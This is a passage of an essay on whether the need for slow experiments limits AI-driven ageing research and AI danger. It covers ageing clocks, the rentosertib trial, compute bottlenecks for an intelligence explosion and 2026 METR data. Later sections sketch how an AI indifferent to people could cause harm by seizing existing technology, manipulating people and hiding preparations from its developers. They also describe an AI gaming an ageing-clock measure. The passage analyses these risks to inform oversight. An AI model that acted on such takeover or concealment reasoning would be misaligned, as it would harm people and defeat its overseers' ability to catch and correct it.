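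The trial would take about 18 years with 1,000 people and just over three months with 100,000. Spending more on recruitment would shorten the wait by less than these figures suggest, because they assume that the drug lowers the risk by its full 20% from the first day. A drug that slows ageing wouldn't do that. When treatment starts, the treated people are as old as the others, and the difference between the groups builds up only as the untreated group ages faster.

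Gompertz's formula gives an idea of how long this takes with 10,000 people, all enrolled on the same day.

| Effect of the treatment | Approximate time until a trial would detect it |
|---|---|
| Halves the risk of death at once | 4 months |
| Lowers the risk by 20% at once | 2.6 years |
| Stops ageing completely | 4 years |
| Halves the speed of ageing | 6 years |

Even if a drug stopped ageing altogether, a trial would take about four years to show it. Recruiting more people also helps much less than before. For the drug that halves the speed of ageing, ten times as many participants would shorten the trial only from six years to about three.

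A short trial can't reveal a harm that takes decades to appear, however many people take part. American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971. Some of their daughters developed a rare cancer, typically in their late teens or early twenties. A three-year trial in a million women would have missed it. An AI that understood hormones far better than the doctors did might have predicted the danger, and that would have been enough reason not to use the drug. A prediction that a new drug has no such danger is harder to rely on.

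### What an ageing clock measures

Researchers would avoid most of this waiting if they could use a blood test instead of counting deaths. The leading candidates are ageing clocks, statistical models that estimate a person's biological age from molecular measurements. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock, which made the idea well known, uses chemical marks at 353 places in a person's DNA. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer clocks that use the levels of many proteins. Wen (2025) built clocks for 11 organs and body systems from 2,448 proteins in the blood of 43,498 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

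To build a simple clock, a researcher measures the proteins of thousands of people of known age and lets a computer find the weights that best predict it. With only two proteins, the result might be

predicted age = 20 + 5*A* + 3*B*

where *A* and *B* are the levels of the two. A person with *A* at 4 and *B* at 10 has a predicted age of 70. If a drug lowers *B* to 9, the clock says 67.

As with any blood marker, changing *B* helps the patient only if *B* causes damage, not if it merely leaks out of damaged tissue. A protein clock is based only on how proteins correlate with age in untreated people. Similarly, a clock that estimated age from photographs of people's hair would be fairly accurate, but dyeing someone's hair would lower its estimate by ten years.

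A clock can be too accurate at estimating age. If it estimated everyone's date of birth perfectly, its result would be the same whether or not a drug had slowed ageing, so it would be useless for testing drugs. Many researchers therefore train clocks to predict death or illness instead. These clocks are better measures of health, but they are still unreliable when a drug directly changes the proteins they measure.

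A drug can improve a predictor of death and still raise the risk of death, as happened in heart medicine. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when a trial counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* points out that any given clock might overstate or understate what a treatment does, and that nobody can currently tell which in advance. To find out, researchers have to compare changes in the clock with what later happened to the patients, preferably across several treatments. That could take many years, but some of the wait may be avoidable because old trials of blood-pressure drugs and statins have already recorded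 who died. Where the blood samples are still frozen, researchers could run the clocks on them now. An AI would be well suited to this work. The results would show whether clocks respond properly to treatments that protect the heart, but not whether they would respond properly to a drug with an entirely new action.

### Rentosertib and the six clocks

A trial of the lung drug rentosertib has now combined AI and ageing clocks. Insilico Medicine designed the drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The company's software picked the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that the software linked TNIK to scarring and to six of the hallmarks of ageing. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, told Fortune (2021) that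 nobody had ever mentioned the target in connection with fibrosis. Like Swanson with fish oil, the software found something in existing data that the people who collected the data had missed.

A second AI system designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it usually takes 12 to 18 months to go from the start of a project to a drug candidate, compared with the conventional two and a half to four years, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules on the way. After that, Zhavoronkov said in Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

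| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | AI identifies the target |
| April 2023 | Phase 2 begins in China |
| June 2025 | Lung results published |
| July 2026 | Insilico launches phase 3 |
| November 2028 | Last of 320 patients joins (planned) |
| December 2029 | First phase 3 results (planned) |
| September 2030 | Approval (hoped for) |

The whole process would take nearly 11 years. The treatment periods in the phase 2 and phase 3 trials are 12 and 52 weeks, about 15 months together, so for this lung disease Kelly's point about the fixed pace of living things explains only a small part of the delay. Insilico expects to need about 26 months to recruit its 320 patients at some 50 hospitals, or one patient per hospital every four months. Better organisation could shorten that a great deal.

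The ageing result came from blood that the phase 2 trial had already collected. The trial had 71 patients, and 42 of them, with an average age of 67, were in the new analysis, which Nature Biotechnology published in September 2026. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* explains that the researchers measured 2,841 proteins before treatment and after two, four and twelve weeks, then ran six clocks built by different groups. All six shifted towards a younger age in treated patients. The biggest effect came at week four in those who took 30 mg twice a day, whom the clocks trained on calendar age put 2.7 to 3.5 years younger. (Öz (2026), in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows*, gives these figures for the patients who took 60 mg once a day, but the reviewers' comments fit the twice-daily group.)

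Something in the treated patients' blood had changed by more than chance would explain. The six clocks, three dosing schedules and three dates make 54 comparisons, of which 21 were statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the data at random, an average of 0.15 were significant.

The results are hard to interpret because everybody in the trial had a serious lung disease. Fibrosis brings inflammation and tissue damage, which raise the clocks' estimates of age, so a drug that only treated the lungs should still make the blood look younger. One reviewer called the findings "entirely consistent with pure disease modification" in the *Peer Review File*. Insilico's team answered that lung improvement and clock improvement were only weakly correlated. The reviewer replied that lung capacity is an incomplete measure of how sick somebody is, since inflammation elsewhere could have eased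 without the lungs holding more air. The reviewer's argument is stronger. The team also showed that the drug altered many of the proteins that the clocks use, but this is nearly the same finding as the change in the clocks' estimates.

Another reason for caution is that each group had only about ten people. The effect on the clocks also peaked at week four and then levelled off or partly reversed, although the patients were still taking the drug. The patients on 60 mg once a day had the largest improvement in their lungs but less consistent changes on the clocks. That could mean the drug affects ageing separately from the lungs, as the team first suggested, but it could also be noise. The analysis also left out patients who dropped out because of severe side effects, which may have made the treated groups look healthier.

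Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told The Next Web that the agreement of the six clocks convinced him more than the size of the effect did, because the models "share neither their features nor their training data". The reviewer disagrees, saying that the clocks share many of the same proteins and were trained on similar outcomes. If the reviewer is right, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent clocks would be. The AI agents that ranked experiments had a similar problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Even if all six clocks are right about the proteins, they could be measuring the treatment's effect on the lungs rather than slower ageing.

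Another reviewer was more favourable, arguing that a clock need not measure a cause of ageing to be useful so long as it reliably predicts outcomes that matter. That is fair, but nobody has yet shown that clocks do this for drugs. Vadim Gladyshev of Harvard, who helped to build one of the clocks, told the New York Times that the study was the first to show clearly that predicted biological age can be reduced. He acknowledged that the study was small and that clocks aren't always reliable (reported in The Star's *Early data indicates an AI-generated drug could slow ageing*, 2026). The obvious next step is to give the drug to people without lung disease, which Insilico has not yet done.

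Zhavoronkov's own statements are in tension. "If your biological age is lower, you are likely to die later," he says in Peoples Gazette's *AI-designed drug shows promise to slow human ageing process* (2026). That is true of untreated people, but it is in doubt for people whose measured biological age has been lowered by a drug. He also told the Wall Street Journal that it would take a decade to prove that the drug works against ageing, if regulators approve it at all. In the same interview, reported in Negrin Ochoa's *Insilico's Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (2026), he called the idea that AI has brought doubled lifespans close "absolute nonsense" and said no drug had ever been clinically proven to extend life. That last remark is literally wrong, since HIV drugs have given patients decades of extra life, but he presumably meant healthy people, for whom it holds.

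### An injection into one eye

Yamanaka's discovery that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryonic state suggested a more radical treatment, called partial reprogramming. Activating these genes weakly or briefly might make a cell younger while leaving it a nerve cell or a skin cell. Activating them too strongly or for too long is dangerous, because cells that lose their specialised identity can form tumours.

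The results in mice are promising but easy to exaggerate. According to *Is biological age reversible?*, a report from a scientific meeting, one brief episode of reprogramming early in life lengthened healthy life by 15% in mice bred to age unusually fast. In 2024 the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that three of Yamanaka's genes had more than doubled the remaining lifespan of very old mice. These mice were already 124 weeks old, and the treated ones lived about 18 more weeks while the untreated ones lived about nine, so total lifespan rose by roughly 7%.

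In January 2026 the FDA cleared the first such treatment, ER-100, for testing in people, as Kim and Burch (2026) report in *The Anti-Aging Therapeutics Boom*. Sinclair, whose earlier hopes for resveratrol were not borne out by the mouse programme, helped invent it. It carries three of the four genes, leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer. In April a doctor in Glendale, California, gave the first injection to a man in his early 70s, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). The man had lost about half his vision to glaucoma, which damages the nerve between the eye and the brain.

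The trial will test whether ER-100 is safe by giving a single injection to 12 people with glaucoma, and may last up to five years. Sinclair chose the eye partly because its defences dampen inflammation and because the FDA prefers enclosed spaces. Those are good reasons to start with the eye, but they limit what the trial can show about the rest of the body.

The man's doctors could know within months whether his sight has improved. An improvement would be remarkable, and would suggest that reprogramming can repair old or injured nerve cells in a person, but it would not show that he had become younger outside one eye. The trial also could not detect an effect on lifespan, since one or two of 12 people his age would probably die within five years regardless of the treatment. Liver and immune cells may also respond differently because they keep dividing, unlike these nerve cells.

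### Could people live to 150?

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that powerful AI might double the human lifespan, to about 150, within 5 to 10 years. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling in a "compressed" 21st century would continue the trend. He argues that people aren't at any theoretical limit, because existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50% and some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks the most important thing missing may be a reliable measure of ageing that would let researchers run experiments quickly.

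The historical trend is his weakest argument, as he partly concedes. Most of the 20th-century gain in life expectancy came from preventing deaths in childhood. An American who had reached 65 could expect about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 in 2000, a gain of half rather than a doubling. The rat figure is higher than the best results for single drugs in the Interventions Testing Program. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that a drug could make an adult human do so.

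Gompertz's formula also suggests that slowing ageing would not be enough for people who are already old. Suppose a group of 70-year-olds receives a treatment that works perfectly and does no harm.

| What the treatment does at 70 | Age by which half the group has died |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86 |
| Halves the speed of ageing from then on | 91 |
| Stops ageing from then on | 105 |
| Restores the body to age 30, after which it ages normally | 123 |

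Even if ageing stopped completely, 70-year-olds would still have a 2% risk of death every year, and half of them would die within 35 years. They would need rejuvenation more than once to reach 150. That makes treatments like ER-100 more relevant to Amodei's forecast than drugs like metformin.

It also helps him, because rejuvenation would be far quicker to demonstrate than slower ageing. In a trial of 1,000 people aged 70, about ten of the 500 untreated ones would die in the first year. If the other 500 had the bodies of 30-year-olds, most likely none would. They would also be visibly fitter, so nobody would need an ageing clock to notice the change. One reader told Asimov Press that 15 years of follow-up would be unnecessary if patients were perfectly healthy, and in this case that argument would be strong.

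Such a trial couldn't show whether the effect lasts, or whether the treated cells turn cancerous 20 years later. A 70-year-old who took the treatment in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2115. The treatments Amodei forecasts could therefore exist decades before anybody could confirm that they let people live to 150.

For smaller effects, he is right that researchers need a better measure, and he specifies that it must be impossible to game. That condition will matter more as AI improves. An AI that searched millions of molecules for the one that most lowered the reading on an ageing clock would be very good at finding drugs that change the reading, including drugs that change nothing else. To rule these out, researchers have to check the measure against illness and death, which takes a long time for a drug that acts slowly.

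Other forecasters are as hopeful. Steele quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, saying that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. The day after the Wall Street Journal published Zhavoronkov's interview, his co-chief executive, Feng Ren, discussed the same 42 patients at a conference in Macau and said, "We might have a chance to stop biological aging" (Vincent, 2026, *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'*).

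The best argument for optimism is longevity escape velocity, which Steele describes as the point at which life expectancy rises by more than a year every year. A treatment then has to keep people alive only until the next one arrives, so nobody has to prove a lifespan of 150. A child of the 1950s might have escaped polio thanks to the new vaccine, avoided a heart attack in the 2000s thanks to statins, and lived to benefit from the cancer treatments of the 2020s. Each of these advances could be tested separately over a few years, without waiting to see how long the child would live.

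Steele says life expectancy rises by a couple of months a year, so progress would have to become about six times faster. Amodei expects AI to make biology roughly ten times faster, which would be enough if gains in life expectancy sped up by as much. They may not, because as people live longer, each additional year of life expectancy requires a larger fall in the risk of death. In 2024, Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990, even though the tools of biology improved enormously over those three decades.

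## Whether the need for experiments limits AI research and AI danger

Even if it takes years to show that a drug slows ageing, dangerous inventions may not take as long. Kelly told readers in his 2008 essay that they could relax. He was mostly answering people who hoped a superintelligence would save them from death, but the advice matters more to people who fear one. For them it is good advice only if AI can't rapidly improve itself and would have to make slow discoveries before it could do great harm, and Kelly's argument about cells doesn't establish either condition.

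### Experiments that run on chips

A typical experiment in AI research is to train two small models, one with a change in the method and one without, and see which does better. Researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide or patients to respond. But the experiments need computer chips, which are scarce and slow to manufacture, so researchers disagree about whether AI could improve itself quickly using only existing chips.

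Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion once AI systems do all the work of AI researchers. Critics replied, much as Kelly had, that nobody can tell which ideas work without running experiments, and that beyond some point extra researchers would only make the wait for chips longer. They added that each new idea would take more experiments to find as the easy ones run out.

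Economists have a standard model for problems like this, in which workers and machines both contribute to a factory's output. If workers can easily replace machines, hiring more workers keeps raising output even if the owner buys no machines. If they can't, output rises for a while and then levels off, because the extra workers have nothing to work with. In AI research, the AI researchers correspond to the workers and the chips to the machines.

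Tom Davidson applied the model to AI in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). On Davidson's assumptions, which include that thinking and chips matter equally today, software would improve this many times faster than now:

| Amount of thinking, with the same chips | If thinking replaces chips as poorly as workers replace machines in US manufacturing | If it replaces them somewhat better | If there is no ceiling |
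|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, used the manufacturing estimate to argue that a software explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient. On that estimate, an infinite number of superintelligences working with today's chips would make AI progress less than six times faster.

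Davidson thinks the ceiling must be higher. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, but the lower rows of the table apply them to a factor of a million and more. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. The median guess among just eight AI researchers was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. That speedup alone would reach the manufacturing ceiling.

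AI researchers can also run more experiments without more chips, because if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of the same kind. Biologists can't speed up ageing experiments in this way, since understanding a mouse better doesn't make it age faster. A sceptic can answer that AI researchers learn what they need only from experiments close in size to the largest models, and that these models keep growing. Davidson replies that progress has not slowed even though laboratories can run fewer of these large experiments than they could ten years ago.

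In the comments on Davidson's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the model has an equally implausible implication in reverse, that unlimited chips with today's researchers would also speed up progress less than sixfold. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose only computer was a man with an abacus could have concluded that modern chips would hardly help. Greenblatt estimated that the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while human labour had grown only a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the two were such poor substitutes for each other, the more plentiful one should be nearly worthless by now, yet companies still pay heavily for both.

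Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple model. The objection is weaker against a version that counts large experiments instead of chips, because the number of large experiments has changed much less. Neither version accounts for experiments that must run one after another. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) says that outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. At that length, only three or four could run in sequence in a year, regardless of how many superintelligences were available. Smaller runs are quicker, so this limits AI research far less than mouse lifespans limit ageing research.

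Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10 to 40%, defined as progress within a year, without new hardware, equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. In Tadepalli's model, this happens only if AI takes over new research tasks fast enough and the computing power it needs for the old ones falls fast enough. Recent data suggest that the first condition is being met but leave the second uncertain. The two estimates define an explosion differently, but neither is low enough to give Kelly's readers much reassurance.

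### What the 2026 data show

In 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. The investigators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

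*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that a twofold speedup from extra labour rules out the strictest views about computing limits, but that the limits could still appear later. This is consistent with the model, in which some economic estimates imply a ceiling of two or lower, too low to allow a doubling. Under the manufacturing estimate, about five times as much thinking would double the speed.

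Another possible explanation for the speedup is that Anthropic began training models at large scale to reason before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, a year earlier. If this explains Anthropic's speedup, the doubling is weak evidence about what happens when AI does the research.

A second set of figures concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on some of OpenAI's own code.

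METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 of these models. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with uncertainty equivalent to 100 equally likely continuations would get down to about 98 after a year at the old rate and 86 at the new one.

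OpenAI's base models have therefore been getting better at prediction much faster, although the usual relationship between computing power and loss would suggest a slowdown. The data don't show why, but gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and put spare computing power to use. That would produce the same graph without AI improving AI. The figures also don't hold the number of chips fixed, so they don't test the argument about computing limits.

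The factor of seven is partly due to how little pretraining loss had changed before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2 can still do far more than GPT-4, because OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of those stages.

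The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the factor ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend. Two indexes that combine many tests of ability show no matching jump, and Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. OpenAI's test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. The finding is good evidence that pretraining was still producing gains, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun.

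### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would, for a while, be superb at AI research but mediocre at everything else. Reed's reason is that AI systems get good at what they practise. Programmers leave their work on the internet as code. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of somebody doing the job, so learning from it is like learning chess from the commentary without seeing the games. A method that learns ten times as much from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.

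Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because an AI with no access to the real task can't tell whether its simulation is right. It would get better at its own tests, but under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This has already happened in programming, where success is comparatively easy to check. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known test. Reed adds that some information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the choice.

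This is Kelly's argument applied to customers and colleagues instead of cells. It is persuasive about an isolated data centre, but AI companies sell their systems to people who use them for all sorts of work, and many copies can learn from what each one encounters. Davidson made a related point in the comments on the 2025 essay. If it takes 1,000 experiments to advance a field by one step, a human expert might take part in ten, while an AI could learn from all 1,000. Another commenter replied that a sense of which experiments are worth doing goes out of date as a field moves on, so an AI would need continual contact with new experiments. They disagreed mainly about whether gathering this experience would take less than a year or considerably longer.

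Reed thinks it would be great news if superintelligence had to come through this slow and public process. But Reed makes an exception for programming, which raises a safety concern because an AI can practise breaking into computers inside a data centre and find out at once whether an attack has worked.

### Harm without new science

The economist Noah Smith has become sceptical about how much the AI safety debate revolves around an intelligence explosion, which he says may be the wrong frame (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). His blog had earlier published the sceptical case on self-improvement itself, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Whichever side is right, an AI could do a great deal of harm without an intelligence explosion and without discovering anything.

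Scientists finished the slow experiments behind today's most destructive technologies decades ago. An AI wouldn't have to repeat them if it could take control of existing technology, which would require skill with computers or people. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England within days, using a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, on machines that nobody had updated. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with computer-generated imitations of senior colleagues. Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario would need new science to make the self-assembling proteins, but not to get a human to mix the vials.

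Harming people is also easier than healing them. Suppose a treatment works only if ten separate things go right, and each has an 80% chance. All ten go right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Someone trying to ruin the treatment needs only one to go wrong, and at least one does 89% of the time. A drug developer must also show that the drug is safe, while an attacker doesn't have to prove anything and can tolerate many failures.

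An AI indifferent to people would ignore rules that slow human researchers down. Many of the delays in drug trials exist to protect people, but such an AI would be willing to deliberately infect them in a challenge trial, for example. Estimates of how long its research would take could therefore be far too long if they include these delays from human medicine, although bodies would respond to its experiments no faster than before.

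These arguments work well for serious harm and less well for the worst outcomes. An attack that needs ten steps to go right, each with an 80% chance, has only an 11% chance of succeeding. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the 1990s, but its attacks killed far fewer people than it hoped. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes, but it would run on chips and electricity that depend on human workers, so it couldn't safely do without people until it had machines to replace them. Designing and building those machines would take physical work, and probably much trial and error.

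### How much time delay buys

Kelly's point about slow experiments is therefore some comfort where an AI needs something new and physical. Each failed attempt takes time, and physical work is hard to hide because a laboratory orders materials, uses electricity, employs people and has accidents. Even secrecy can reveal a project. In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

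But hardly anybody else drew that conclusion, and most of the world learned of the bomb when it fell. Signs help only if somebody is looking for them, understands them and has the power to act. An AI working for a drug company would already have a laboratory and a good reason for most of its orders, so its preparations might look like ordinary work.

Preparations that involve only computers are even harder to detect. In March 2020, hackers slipped malicious code into an update of a network management program made by SolarWinds. Around 18,000 customers installed it, including US government departments, and nobody raised the alarm publicly until December. The hackers didn't have to wait for cell cultures or deliveries, and they didn't need a building that someone might have noticed.

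Waiting is also risky for the AI, because its developers might discover what it intends or replace it with a newer model. If dangerous discoveries take five years rather than five days, people have far more chances to catch a mistake. The delay is a reason to watch laboratories and their suppliers during those years rather than to relax.

### Estimating one technology at a time

How many years people would have depends on the technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular inventions are. Some forecasters expect molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light within a year or two of automated AI research. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it did all the research on itself, but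 doubts that anyone has shown that such technologies would follow so soon.

Its proposal has three steps. Researchers would first choose a technology and define it exactly, for example a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself from local materials. They would then state their assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. Finally, they would estimate how long the work would take or what it would need, and see how the estimate changes with the assumptions. Epoch AI knows of one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

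Epoch AI's best precedent is rocketry. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that relates a rocket's final speed *v* to the speed *u* of its exhaust:

weight when full / weight when empty = e^(*v*/*u*)

To escape the Earth, a rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh 13 times as much full as empty, which is difficult but possible. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly one kilometre a second, it would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could use the rocket equation to rule out gunpowder and recommend hydrogen and oxygen without launching anything. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, after many failed tests. The equation showed that the journey was possible, but it couldn't be used to predict how many rockets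 would fail first, and an estimate of calendar time depends mainly on that number.

Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples and that a list of failed predictions might look much worse. It also answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could build something within a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too. Estimates of this kind could therefore show that a dangerous technology is close, but they couldn't prove that one is far away, because a superintelligence might find a route that human experts would miss.
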